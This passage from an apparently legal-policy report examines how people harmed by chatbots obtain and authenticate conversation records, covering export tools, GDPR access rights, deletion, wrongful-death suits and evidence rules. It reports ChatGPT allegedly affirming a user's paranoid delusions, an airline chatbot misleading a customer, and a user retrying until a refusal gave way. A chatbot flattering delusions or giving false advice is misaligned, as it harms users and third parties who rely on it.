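| Users can do only what the interface allows | Most users lack the skill to get round it | The same is true of most users, but the interface lets them generate new replies, and the developer's staff can work behind it | Only in part |
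| The accused is another person | He has his own memory of events and a copy of the messages | The other speaker is a model that the developer runs | No |
| Someone neutral can vouch for the messages | Discord can | The developer can, but it is a party | Depends on whether signatures or an outside witness can replace a neutral platform |

Wang and colleagues trust the platform because it is less involved in members' quarrels than community moderators are. Users seem to share this view to some extent, since in the earlier interviews they trusted platform moderators more than community moderators not to abuse their power.

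The accused party is often the AI developer. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in one week of October. In another case, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI after her son killed her and then himself (Fortune, 2025). The estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his paranoid delusions about her. The conversations were his, and he is dead, so no participant is left to forward a message or record a screen.

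Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, and a few said that companies had responded to reports of harm with blame or silence. One said that when people raised a problem on a forum, the lead developer would answer, "you must have said it somewhere, and the AI picked up on it". The developer could check that claim by searching the log, but the user could refute it only with her complete chat history. Another participant said that a moderator for Replika, a companion app, suggested the user had probably been trying to trick the chatbot into breaking its rules.

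The interviewees came from Reddit communities devoted to AI companions, and the researchers accepted their accounts without checking them. In *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), users of Gemini, Mistral and Claude also reported that their feedback and support emails went unanswered. The Discord designs require a complainant to depend on the developer's good faith. These reports show why she might not want to, though they don't show that a developer altered a log.

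When the company that keeps the records is a party to the dispute, people also argue about how it keeps them. News organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement have accused it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search them for the publishers' content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. These are an opponent's allegations, but two Discord members who disagree about a threat would rarely have a reason to make similar ones about Discord.

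The premise can still hold when someone other than the developer runs the channel. If a user talks to a company's chatbot through a bot on Discord, Discord has the messages but did not build the model. Discord's verified copy of the messages would be about as good as one in a harassment case, although it would contain nothing from the developer's system record.

### What a chatbot's interface allows

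The assumption about users' technical ability is reasonable for most people, though someone claiming damages has more reason to learn how to edit a web page than someone quarrelling on Discord. The larger problem is that users can produce a misleading conversation without forging anything. In *VCT*, a design for verifiable chatbot records, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that users can edit earlier prompts, ask for new replies, delete messages and continue along different branches. It is then unclear which sequence of messages counts as the true conversation.

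Suppose a model recommends 40 mg in 2 per cent of its replies to a question, and the replies are independent. A user who asks once has a 2 per cent chance of seeing the error. If she generates 50 replies, her chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. Verified forwarding would correctly certify the bad reply, and a screen recording would show it. One user whom Eom and colleagues interviewed described doing something similar with refusals, pressing "retry" until the fifth attempt went through.

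The user can also instruct the chatbot to answer the next question with "take 40 mg", then disclose only the question and the answer. A Discord user can't make the other person's account send a message of her choosing through the normal interface. Selective disclosure is therefore more dangerous with a chatbot than with a person, and a certified message needs a certified record of what came before it and how many other replies the user generated.

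Wang and colleagues could restrict what community moderators do by changing the buttons that Discord gives them, but the interface does not limit the developer's employees, who have access to the database. Xing and colleagues note that providers alone control how they store and present the history.

### When the other speaker is a model

A person accused of harassment can say what he remembers, produce his own copy of the messages and object that the reporter left some out, but a chatbot cannot do this independently. If an investigator asks it what it said last month, it generates a new answer, which may draw on a stored record but doesn't make that record more reliable. An ordinary chat also has no other participants who could act as witnesses or check the parts the user blacked out. The developer can check them because it holds the full conversation, and it will have a strong reason to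 point out any omitted material that hurts the user's case.

Identifying the source is also harder with a chatbot. A Discord moderator can tell from an account identifier which account to punish, but the name "ChatGPT" at the top of a reply does not identify the model that wrote it. The conversation also proves less. A moderator can decide a case after reading a threat in a Discord message, because the message itself breaks the rule, but someone who reads a wrong dose in a chatbot's reply still has to find out what caused it.

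In other ways, it is easier to complain about a model than about a person. The model won't threaten the user afterwards, and it has no private life that her evidence might expose. The developer could close her account, but the developer already knows who she is, so hiding her identity would serve little purpose.

### Finding a replacement for the neutral platform

Encryption researchers have studied how users can give evidence to platforms that cannot read their messages. The usual technique, message franking, lets a recipient prove to the platform what someone sent her. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) extends this to parts of conversations, showing the order of the messages and any gaps, but the scheme still depends on trusting the platform to check reports.

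A developer could sign its chatbot's replies so that anyone could detect a later change. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signing the responses of hosted models, acknowledges that a signature does not rule out hidden prompts or prove which exact model produced the reply. If the signer is malicious, the signature proves only that it signed the reply. Even a self-interested developer's signature could be valuable if the user received it at the time of the reply, because before anyone has complained, the developer does not know which conversation it will later want to change. In the dosage case, the signature would prevent the developer from denying the 40 mg reply, and would also reveal if the user had typed in the extra zero herself.

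### Using the designs against a developer

Most of the Discord designs would still be useful for the transcript, with some changes. Verified forwarding could become an export button that adds the time, the model version and the number of replies the user generated. A refreshed screen recording would show what the developer's server displayed that day, which protects well against forgery by the user but not against an earlier change to the log. The sliding window would need to be longer. A Discord user usually knows at once that someone has threatened her, but the man with bromide poisoning had been taking bromide for three months before he reached hospital. A window of ten messages, or even 30 days, would no longer have included the advice.

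The larger change is in who discloses the evidence. Wang and colleagues designed their controls for the reporting user's disclosures, because in a harassment case she has the evidence that moderators lack. In a complaint about an AI system, the developer has most of the evidence, and it too can disclose in stages. A reviewer could ask for the filter output on one reply and explain why it matters, and the developer would have to supply it or lose some credibility. The other choices also have counterparts. The request could cover one reply or every reply to the same question. The developer could reveal a safety score while hiding the rule that produced it, or show the rule only to an independent expert. But the developer should not have the final say on what to withhold, for the same reason that Wang and colleagues do not leave that decision entirely to the user.

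## How an affected person gets the record

How easily someone can get a chatbot conversation depends mostly on whose account holds it. The user in the dosage case can usually download her chats within a week. If she has deleted them, the developer may erase its copy within a month. If she dies, her family may need a court's help to get them. A person harmed by somebody else's conversations will almost certainly need a court's help too.

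### A living user with an account

The dosage user should first save what is on her screen, including both replies if she generated two, because this takes a few minutes and needs nobody's permission. She should then request a copy of her data. OpenAI's help page *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* explains that users can do this from the settings menu or through an online Privacy Portal. The copy can take up to seven days. If she used the settings menu, the download link expires after 24 hours and works only while she is signed in to the same account. The file contains her conversations in JSON, a structured text format, along with other account data and a viewer that opens in a browser.

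Claude has a similar tool, which also sends a link that expires after 24 hours. Anthropic's *How can I export my Claude data?* says the tool works on the web and in the desktop app but not in the phone apps.

OpenAI describes the export as chat history and "other relevant account data". The help page doesn't mention hidden instructions, filter outputs or staff reviews, so the export probably contains little of the system record. The user should also check that the file contains both replies. If something is missing, OpenAI asks users to contact support with approximate dates and say whether it still appears in ChatGPT.

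Someone who used ChatGPT at work may be unable to export their data. In Business, Enterprise and Healthcare workspaces, users have to ask the workspace owner for it, and in university accounts, whether users can export it depends on their role and the settings. An employee who blames an assistant that her employer chose would have to ask the employer, which may be another defendant. OpenAI advises people to download and check their data before moving a personal account into a managed workspace, because they may lose access to the data afterwards.

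### What the European right of access adds

A user in the European Union can demand more than the export tool offers. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles her to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about her. The organisation must also tell her why it uses the data, who has received it and how long it expects to keep it. It has one month to answer, or up to three if the request is complex, and the first copy is free. If the organisation ignores her, she can complain to a national data protection authority or go to court.

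Californians have a similar right under state law. OpenAI's deadline there is 45 days, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. OpenAI verifies the identity of anyone who makes a formal request. A lawyer or other agent needs the user's signed written permission, according to another ConductAtlas summary.

Article 15 covers the system record only where it counts as personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), a dispute over an Irish accountancy exam, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them were his personal data, but the exam questions were not. The court was applying the law that the GDPR replaced, but its ruling is still a useful guide. A safety score attached to a user's message resembles an examiner's comment, while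 a system prompt that is the same for every user is more like an exam question.

The table applies this reasoning to the dosage case. Its entries are inferences from rulings about other kinds of record.

| Part of the system record | Does Article 15 reach it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | Yes | It consists of details about her |
| Filter outputs and safety scores | Probably | They assess what she wrote |
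| Staff reviews | Probably, but seldom the reviewers' names | The notes concern her conversation, and employees have privacy rights too |
| Reasoning traces and tool calls | Probably, if the developer stored them with her chat | They respond to her question and may refer to her health |
| Model version and sampling settings | Unclear | They describe the software, but the developer may store them with her messages |
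| System prompt | Probably not, unless it contains details about her | Other users' conversations start with the same text |
| Change logs | No | They concern the product |

The entry on staff reviews draws on *Pankki S* (2023), in which a customer of a Finnish bank learned that employees had looked at his data. The Court held that he could find out when and why they had looked, but generally not who they were. The dosage user could therefore ask when and why anyone at the company opened her conversation. Staff do read some conversations. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares how five chatbot services handle conversations, including how human annotators review them.

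Companies can withhold material to protect trade secrets or other people's rights, but they cannot use those grounds to refuse everything. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a woman was refused a phone contract because of an automated credit check and wanted to know why. The Court ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

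The request must also go to the right company. OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* for European users does not apply to content that OpenAI processes for business customers, such as companies that build their own chatbots on its models. If the dosage came from a pharmacy's chatbot, the user would normally have to ask the pharmacy, which may never have received the model settings or filter outputs.

Under current case law, it doesn't matter that she wants the data to claim damages, but that could change. In *FT v DW* (2023), a patient who suspected mistakes in his dental treatment asked for his records, and the Court held that the dentist had to supply a first copy free even if the patient's purpose had nothing to do with data protection. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting organisations refuse a request, or charge for it, when someone abuses the right of access for purposes other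 than protecting her data. The privacy group noyb objected that an employer could then turn away a worker who wanted a record of her hours to claim unpaid wages.

A chatbot user preparing a lawsuit would be in much the same position as that worker, although a court might decide that seeking evidence for an honest claim is not abuse. The amendment takes effect only if the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopt it, so the user should check its status before relying on the 2023 ruling.

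Article 15 does not oblige a company to explain why its model produced 40 mg. The user would probably have to sue to get the system prompt and the change logs through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which a court can make each side hand over relevant records. Discovery covers more than an access request, but it costs more and takes much longer.

### A user who deleted the conversation

When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from her account at once. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says the company then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. Neither she nor OpenAI's support staff can restore it, even by exporting her data. OpenAI may keep temporary chats, which do not appear in a user's history unless she saves them, for up to 30 days.

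OpenAI keeps a deleted chat longer if security or a legal obligation requires it. It may also keep a chat that it has already separated from the user's identity, though she would have trouble proving that the chat was hers. If she uploaded a photograph of the medicine box and ChatGPT saved it to her library, deleting the chat does not delete the photograph. In Enterprise workspaces, some unsaved files expire after 48 hours, so a file can disappear while the chat remains.

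OpenAI may erase a deleted chat before it has to answer a request for access to it. Suppose the user deletes the chat on 1 March, falls ill on 20 March and sends an access request the next day. OpenAI may erase the chat by 31 March, but the normal deadline for answering her is 21 April. She should ask the company at once to preserve the conversation, identifying it by account, date and subject. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit has a duty to keep relevant evidence, and a clear letter makes it hard for the company to deny later that it expected one.

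Police can use a more formal procedure. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2025) commits to preserving a user's data for 90 days after a valid request from an American agency, and for another 90 if the agency asks for an extension. The policy is not for users or civil litigants. Lee (2026) explains in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* that police in Canada can demand preservation without first going to a judge.

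A court can also stop deletion, but a broad order affects many people who have nothing to do with the dispute. In 2025 a judge in the news organisations' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted. OpenAI and the EFF, a digital rights group, opposed the order. The EFF argued that the court had disregarded the privacy of millions of people without a reasonable basis for expecting to find evidence, but accepted that narrower preservation orders are common in litigation. These objections don't apply when a person asks for their own chats from one week to be kept.

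If the developer's copy is gone, her own devices are the best remaining place to look. Investigators have recovered deleted history from ChatGPT's Windows application. She may also have an old export or have emailed the answer to someone.

### The family of a user who has died

Relatives who can unlock the dead person's phone may be able to read the chats there, or request an export and collect the link from the person's email. Without that access, they have few ordinary ways to get the record. The GDPR does not cover dead people's data, although member states can make their own rules. OpenAI requires an agent to have the user's signed permission, which only a living user can sign.

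Some technology companies let users plan what happens to their data after they die. A post on veda.ng, a personal blog, describes Google's Inactive Account Manager, which lets a user choose up to ten people who may download selected data once the account has been idle for a set number of months. Apple has a similar arrangement, in which access reportedly lasts three years. OpenAI had no clear policy on a user's data after death when Ars Technica looked into it, according to Particle News' *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide*.

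American law may let the representative of an estate obtain a dead person's conversations with an AI system. Most states have adopted a version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, a model law under which a company must release the content of a dead person's electronic communications if that person consented or a court directs it. In *Ajemian v. Yahoo!* (2017), the highest court in Massachusetts held that the representatives of a dead man's estate could consent on his behalf to the release of his emails. Lawmakers wrote these rules with messages between people in mind, and courts may treat conversations with a chatbot differently.

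A developer has good reasons to ask for proof of authority before releasing a dead user's record. The user may have told the chatbot things she was hiding from the relatives who now want the record. A person who claims to be grieving may be a stranger or someone she feared. These reasons are much weaker once a court has appointed someone to represent the estate.

### The Soelberg and Adams estates

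The estates of Stein-Erik Soelberg, a ChatGPT user, and his mother, Suzanne Adams, who never used it, both filed lawsuits over their deaths. Soelberg had posted several hours of YouTube videos showing him scrolling through his ChatGPT conversations. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*, report that in the videos the chatbot tells him he isn't mentally ill and affirms his suspicions of a conspiracy. The public chats contain no specific discussion of killing his mother or himself.

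Soelberg chose what to film, so the videos can show some of ChatGPT's replies but not what it said in the conversations he left out. In December 2025 Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft in a California state court. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* describes the suit as the first against an AI company over harm to a third party. According to Particle News, the complaint alleges that OpenAI declined to provide the full conversation history and cited a separate confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's public statement called the deaths heartbreaking and did not address the merits of the allegations.

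On 3 February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped the case with 11 others, including the Raine family's suit over their son's suicide. OpenAI and the plaintiffs in seven of the cases supported the grouping. Matthew Raine and the bank that acts for Adams's estate opposed it.

The judge paused all 12 cases until the group had its own judge. Meanwhile, the lawyers had to keep negotiating over unfinished discovery, but nobody could file a motion about it, so the estate could not ask the court to compel OpenAI to produce the missing chats.

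Grouping the cases makes sense for much of the system record. The plaintiffs who requested the grouping expected "wide ranging discovery of terabytes of electronically stored data", and it is better to search OpenAI's files on how it designed and tested GPT-4o once than a dozen times. Grouping makes less sense for one man's chat history, which OpenAI could presumably retrieve by looking up his account, but his estate still had to wait with the other plaintiffs.

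By August Judge Ethan Schulman was presiding over the group and had approved four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, filed three new suits that it expected to join the group. None of these steps required OpenAI to hand over the rest of Soelberg's conversations.

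Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's own estate, sued separately in federal court. OpenAI asked the judge, Richard Seeborg, to pause or dismiss her case because it resembled the one in state court. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that he refused in April 2026, partly because a chatbot that encourages violence against someone else does not necessarily encourage self-harm in the same way.

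The two estates have different claims to the chats. Lyons represents the account holder, so she can argue that she may consent to their release on his behalf. Adams's executor can't make that argument and has to show that the estate's need for the evidence outweighs the dead account holder's privacy.

### Someone hurt by another person's use

A person who has never used the chatbot has no account data to export. If a son accuses his mother in a conversation with the chatbot, the conversation contains her personal data as well as his, so in Europe she could make an access request while she is alive. But the company would have to find the passages about her and protect her son's privacy, so she would be unlikely to receive the whole conversation.

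In an American lawsuit between private parties, each side usually gets evidence from an outside company with a subpoena, a legal order to hand it over. *From Prompt to Production*, an article for Colorado lawyers, argues that this probably won't work for chat content because the Stored Communications Act, a federal law, restricts certain service providers from revealing the contents of stored communications. If that is right, the injured person has to get the conversation from the user who had it.

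One subpoena to OpenAI failed for a different reason. Alpha Tech Lending was suing its former president, John Recchio, who was representing himself, and wanted records of how he had used ChatGPT in the case. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) reports that New York Justice Rhonda Fischer blocked the subpoena in June 2026 because the chats were part of his preparation for litigation. The plaintiffs said they would appeal. Fischer's reasoning would not protect conversations like Soelberg's, which had nothing to do with a lawsuit.

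Police have more power than private litigants to obtain chat records. OpenAI's policy requires a warrant or its equivalent before the company gives American police the content of a user's chats, except in emergencies that involve a risk of death or serious injury. An injured person can report a crime and hope that the police apply for a warrant. But the police decide what to request, and they may not share what they receive with her during the investigation.

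The developers' privacy concerns are strongest when the person asking for the chats is not the user. Christakis argues that people censor themselves when they are unsure whether their chats are confidential, and someone who expects her neighbour's lawyer to read her questions may not ask about her medicine. OpenAI (2025) raised similar concerns when it fought an order to give the news organisations 20 million chats, but a judge upheld the order (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). These concerns are genuine even when secrecy also helps the company.

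### The Tumbler Ridge chats

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she had opened another. Victims, their families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence in federal court in California. By late 2026, the plaintiffs knew enough about her chats to propose specific redactions, and the parties were disputing whether the public could read the chats too.

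OpenAI asked the court to seal the chats, which would have kept them out of the public file. It cited British Columbia's privacy law, the Stored Communications Act, and an investigation by the RCMP, Canada's national police force. These concerns had some basis, since publishing a person's private conversations can expose other people mentioned in them, and publishing evidence during an investigation can influence witnesses.

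On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal the chats as a whole, for reasons reported in CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had to show specific, compelling reasons for secrecy that outweighed the public's traditional access to court records, and she found that it had not. Neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for sealing, and the province opposed it. Although the motions had been pending for more than a month, nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. Many of the messages had already appeared in the press, so she called a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate". She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT.

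Corley allowed only narrow redactions, which the plaintiffs had requested. Conversations about weapons and explosives stay out of the public release, and the parties have 14 days to meet about a limited proposal for sealing them. The court is also withholding some names for safety reasons, according to Lee. The plaintiffs also wanted to redact possible sexual content because the user had identified herself as a minor. Corley refused, since ChatGPT's responses to such a user are a central issue in the case.

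She ordered the release of the remaining chats on 8 December. Lee wrote that day that the unsealing was scheduled, which does not confirm that it took place.

The ruling may help other injured people less than it first appears to. Corley found only that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act covers a chatbot, and another judge could accept a better argument that it does. The ruling also concerns what the public may read, so it doesn't give anyone a right to obtain chats that are not yet in the court file.

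The plaintiffs also need evidence that isn't in the transcript. A central question is why OpenAI banned the first account without alerting the police, and the answer is in the company's internal records. paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting, and that the company is challenging the order. Lee writes that the commissioner is reportedly seeking both the chats and the records of OpenAI's decision about the account.

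### Chats held by a bankrupt developer

All these routes depend on the developer still existing when someone asks for the record. Character.AI, a chatbot company facing lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) that the attorneys general objected to including the conversations in a sale. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that user data would go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

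An adult who needs old chats as evidence would then have to ask the new owner, so it would be wise to copy them before the sale closes. The new owner might be more willing to help than the old one. American bankruptcy law often lets a buyer take a company's assets without its old debts. A buyer that owes nothing for past harm has less reason to hide a damaging conversation, but also less reason to pay to store it.

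The exception for minors protects children's privacy, but it could make the evidence in the most serious cases harder to preserve. The children's conversations would stay with a company that has sold its business and may soon have no staff who can search them. Bankruptcy also normally pauses lawsuits against the company, so a family can't count on ordinary discovery in the meantime. The family would have to ask the bankruptcy court to order that the child's chats be preserved, along with the model versions and filter records needed to interpret them. Some of those versions and records may by then belong to the buyer.

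## What courts accept as a genuine chat record

Someone who has obtained a chat record may still have to show a court that it is genuine. In American federal courts, Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party offering it says it is, even if the judge disagrees. A judge might think there is only a 30 per cent chance that the dosage user's screenshot is genuine, but the jury should still see it if a reasonable juror could find that it probably is.

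### Admitting a record and believing it

The usual way to meet this test is to call a witness who knows what the item is. *Authenticating Digital Evidence* (Grimm, Capra and Joseph, 2017) applies the same rule to emails, texts and Facebook posts as to paper. In *State v. Gray* (2014), one of several North Carolina cases that the UNC School of Government describes, a court accepted photographs of text messages. The recipient and the detective who had photographed the messages both testified. In *State v. Crawley* (2011), a phone company employee and a detective identified phone records, and the court left any doubts about the records' accuracy to the jury.

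The jury can still decide that an admitted record is false, and the opposing party can give it reasons to do so. But the court might exclude a general warning that fakes are easy to make. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) cites with approval, a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how to fake a text message, because nothing linked the demonstration to the texts in the case. Likewise, a developer disputing a user's screenshot, or a user disputing the developer's log, would need a reason to doubt that particular record.

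A party can also authenticate a computer record under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the process or system that produced it and showing that the process or system gives accurate results. Since 2017, a written certificate has been able to replace a live witness, under Rule 902(13) for records that an electronic process generates and under Rule 902(14) for data copied from a device or file. The party must give the other side notice and a fair chance to object. A certificate under Rule 902(13) establishes that the record is authentic, but the opponent can still argue that the information in it is unreliable.

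Parties seldom rely on Rule 901(b)(9) itself. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, found 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that dealt with authentication under the rule. The party offering the evidence had used it in only two of them, while 13 mentioned a witness with knowledge as a method. Because the provision refers to accurate results, some courts demand more under it than Rule 901(a) would suggest. A New York court declined to approve spreadsheets of encrypted messages in advance because the government's certificate did nothing to establish their origins or reliability. A court in Mississippi found certificates for a UPS truck's tracking data inadequate because they did not address the system's accuracy.

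A developer that wants to certify its log should state that the log is authentic and also explain how the service writes and stores each message, who can change messages, and whether the log includes replies that the user discarded.

### How each kind of record can go wrong

A user might bring her conversation to court in any of five forms. None is difficult to get admitted if the right witness is available, but all five could be altered or faked.

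| Record | How it could meet the test | How someone could fake or alter it | What could expose this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | The user testifies that it shows what she saw | Edit the text in the browser first, or edit the image afterwards | An export, or the developer's log |
| Screen recording | The person who made it testifies | Edit the page first, or use a browser add-on that changes the text again after every refresh | A second recording on a computer the user does not control |
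| Exported file | The user describes how she downloaded it | Change a digit in a text editor | A fresh export from the same account |
| Share link | Someone who opened it testifies about the page | Link to a look-alike site, or stage the conversation before sharing it | The web address, and the rest of the chat history |
| Seized device | An examiner describes or certifies the extraction | Change the stored files before the seizure | File dates, other copies, or the developer's log |

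Faking a screenshot takes very little skill. Common desktop browsers include tools for rewriting the text of the page on screen. The browser displays any change, such as an extra zero, in the correct font, so the screenshot has none of the mismatched lettering that gave away the forger on Discord.

An export contains more of the conversation than a screenshot but may not prove where it came from. Craig Ball, an electronic evidence specialist, exported his own ChatGPT history for *Can generative AI prompts be used for evidence?*, published in ABA Journal in early 2024. The file had all his chats but lacked proper timestamps and a user name. Ball wondered how a court could tell whether a user had made such a file herself. Exports may have improved since then, but a user should still keep the original download untouched and the email that delivered it. A digital signature from the developer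 would give better protection.

A share link opens a copy of the conversation on the developer's own website, where the user can't simply retype a reply. She can still choose what to share, and either she or the developer may be able to take the page down. Anyone relying on a link should save the page and note the date while the link still works.

When a device is seized, an examiner usually copies its data and compares the hash of the copy with that of the original. A hash is a short code computed from the data, and it changes if any character changes. Matching hashes therefore show that the copying altered nothing, but they can't show whether the owner changed the files beforehand. This limit matters most when the model runs on the user's own computer, because there may be no server log to compare with the files.

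A summary by the chatbot is a poor substitute for any of these. *From Novelty to Evidence*, a guide by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, suggests asking the opposing party to have their chatbot produce an "audit report" of conversations about the lawsuit. The sample prompt tells the chatbot not to invent timestamps or content, but it may do so anyway. The report might help lawyers find relevant conversations, which they should then obtain in their original form. The guide also advises preserving the underlying history to avoid disputes over authenticity.

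### The 40 mg screenshot and the 4 mg log

A federal court would probably admit both records in the dosage case. The user would testify that she took the screenshot and that it shows the reply she saw. A developer employee would testify or certify that the service stores messages automatically and that the entry for her conversation shows 4 mg. The judge could let the jury see both records without deciding which is right.

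The evidence each side needs depends on what it claims its record is. If the user says only that the screenshot shows what was on her screen, her own testimony is enough. If she says it shows the whole conversation, she needs evidence of what came before and after. The developer's employee can explain what the database contains but did not see her screen. If the user generated two replies to the same prompt, the two records could differ even though both are genuine and both witnesses are telling the truth.

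To choose between the records, the jury would need evidence that neither side prepared for the trial, such as an export from the day after the conversation, the original image file, or message identifiers showing that the two records concern different replies. If the jurors still can't decide, the user loses, because a claimant normally has to prove her case on the balance of probabilities. Shin's model would place the burden of proof on the developer, which is more likely to have the evidence.

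The test is harder to meet when the user has died, because perhaps nobody else saw the conversation. The user's family could use a certified copy of the phone or the developer's own record. If the developer handed over that record in discovery, it would have difficulty arguing later that the record was not genuine.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a well-known Canadian case over a chatbot's advice, a customer won with a screenshot whose authenticity was not in dispute. Jake Moffatt was booking flights on Air Canada's website after a grandmother's death in November 2022. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision quotes the screenshot, in which the airline's chatbot invited people who had already travelled to apply for a reduced bereavement fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The chatbot's reply also linked to a page with the opposite rule,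 that the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt applied within a week of booking, but Air Canada refused the refund.

Air Canada produced a screenshot of part of the linked page. It gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the decision mentions no log of the chat. The airline also relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but did not supply the relevant part, so the tribunal held that it had not proved a contractual defence. A year before the decision, an Air Canada representative had received the chat screenshot by email and admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", which left little room to dispute what it had told Moffatt.

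Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from a chatbot, an argument the tribunal member called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the airline had committed negligent misrepresentation. It owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and should have known it was responsible for everything on its website. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was right and another wrong.

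Air Canada's failure to provide evidence also affected how much Moffatt received. Moffatt reported that an agent had quoted a bereavement fare of about $380 each way. Air Canada denied all the allegations in general terms but offered no other figure, although it was in the best position to know its own fares. The tribunal drew an adverse inference (a conclusion against a party that fails to provide relevant evidence) and accepted $380. It awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

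A small-claims setting makes this kind of case much easier to bring. The tribunal can accept relevant information that a court would exclude, so Moffatt did not have to satisfy an equivalent of Rule 901. The tribunal decided the case from documents, without an oral hearing. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. The tribunal's fees were $125.

Relaxed rules do not make a doubtful screenshot more believable, and Moffatt still had to prove the claim on the balance of probabilities. If Air Canada had called the screenshot a forgery, the tribunal would have had to compare competing records in a procedure designed for speed and low cost. The tribunal hears small claims only up to $5,000, according to the Canadian law firm Lerners, and a user who needed hospital treatment might have lost far more. Moffatt also needed no system record, because the airline's own web page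 showed that the chatbot was wrong.

### The stalled proposals on AI evidence

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, has worked on two proposals about AI. Rule 707 would require a party that offers certain AI output without an expert witness to show that the output is reliable. Rule 901(c) would raise the standard for authenticating suspected deepfakes, which are fabrications made with generative AI.

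Neither is in force. The committee published Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. In May 2026 it rewrote the rule so that the party offering the output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system produced it. It chose to consult specialists before publishing the new version. According to the *Texas Law Review* essay, the rule could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Rule 901(c) was still an unapproved working draft when the committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project. Ontario is also drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the text was due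 in November.

The federal committee has been cautious partly because deepfake disputes seem rare. In a survey of federal judges, only 15 of 931 respondents had encountered one. Some committee members also argued that courts have long experience with forgeries and that offering fake evidence is already a crime. Brinsa objects that the survey could count only fakes that somebody noticed and challenged. In a Texas case, fabricated audiovisual evidence led to an indictment, and the fabrication was revealed in open court only when the informant who had supplied it was sentenced.

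As currently worded, Rule 707 would probably not apply to the chatbot's 40 mg reply. The rule covers AI output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a human witness. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) describes such output as "tantamount to an expert opinion". The user offers the reply to show what the service told her, not to prove that 40 mg is a safe dose, and her case depends on the reply being wrong. Ordinary authentication under Rule 901 would be enough.

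The same output could fall under Rule 707 if a party used it for another purpose. If the developer asked a model whether the screenshot was a forgery and offered the answer without an expert, the rule would probably apply, because the developer would be relying on the model's judgement. Whether the rule applied to a safety score would also depend on how it was used. A family might offer a high score to show that the developer had received a warning about a user. They would then need to prove only that the system had produced the score. Offering it to prove that the user was suicidal would be much closer to expert testimony.

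Rule 901(c) would not cover a genuine chatbot reply merely because generative AI wrote it. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, gave a similar answer when the Justice Department asked about AI-generated images in child exploitation cases. He explained that prosecutors who admit an image is artificial are not presenting it as something else. The same reasoning applies to a real chatbot reply that is offered as a chatbot reply.

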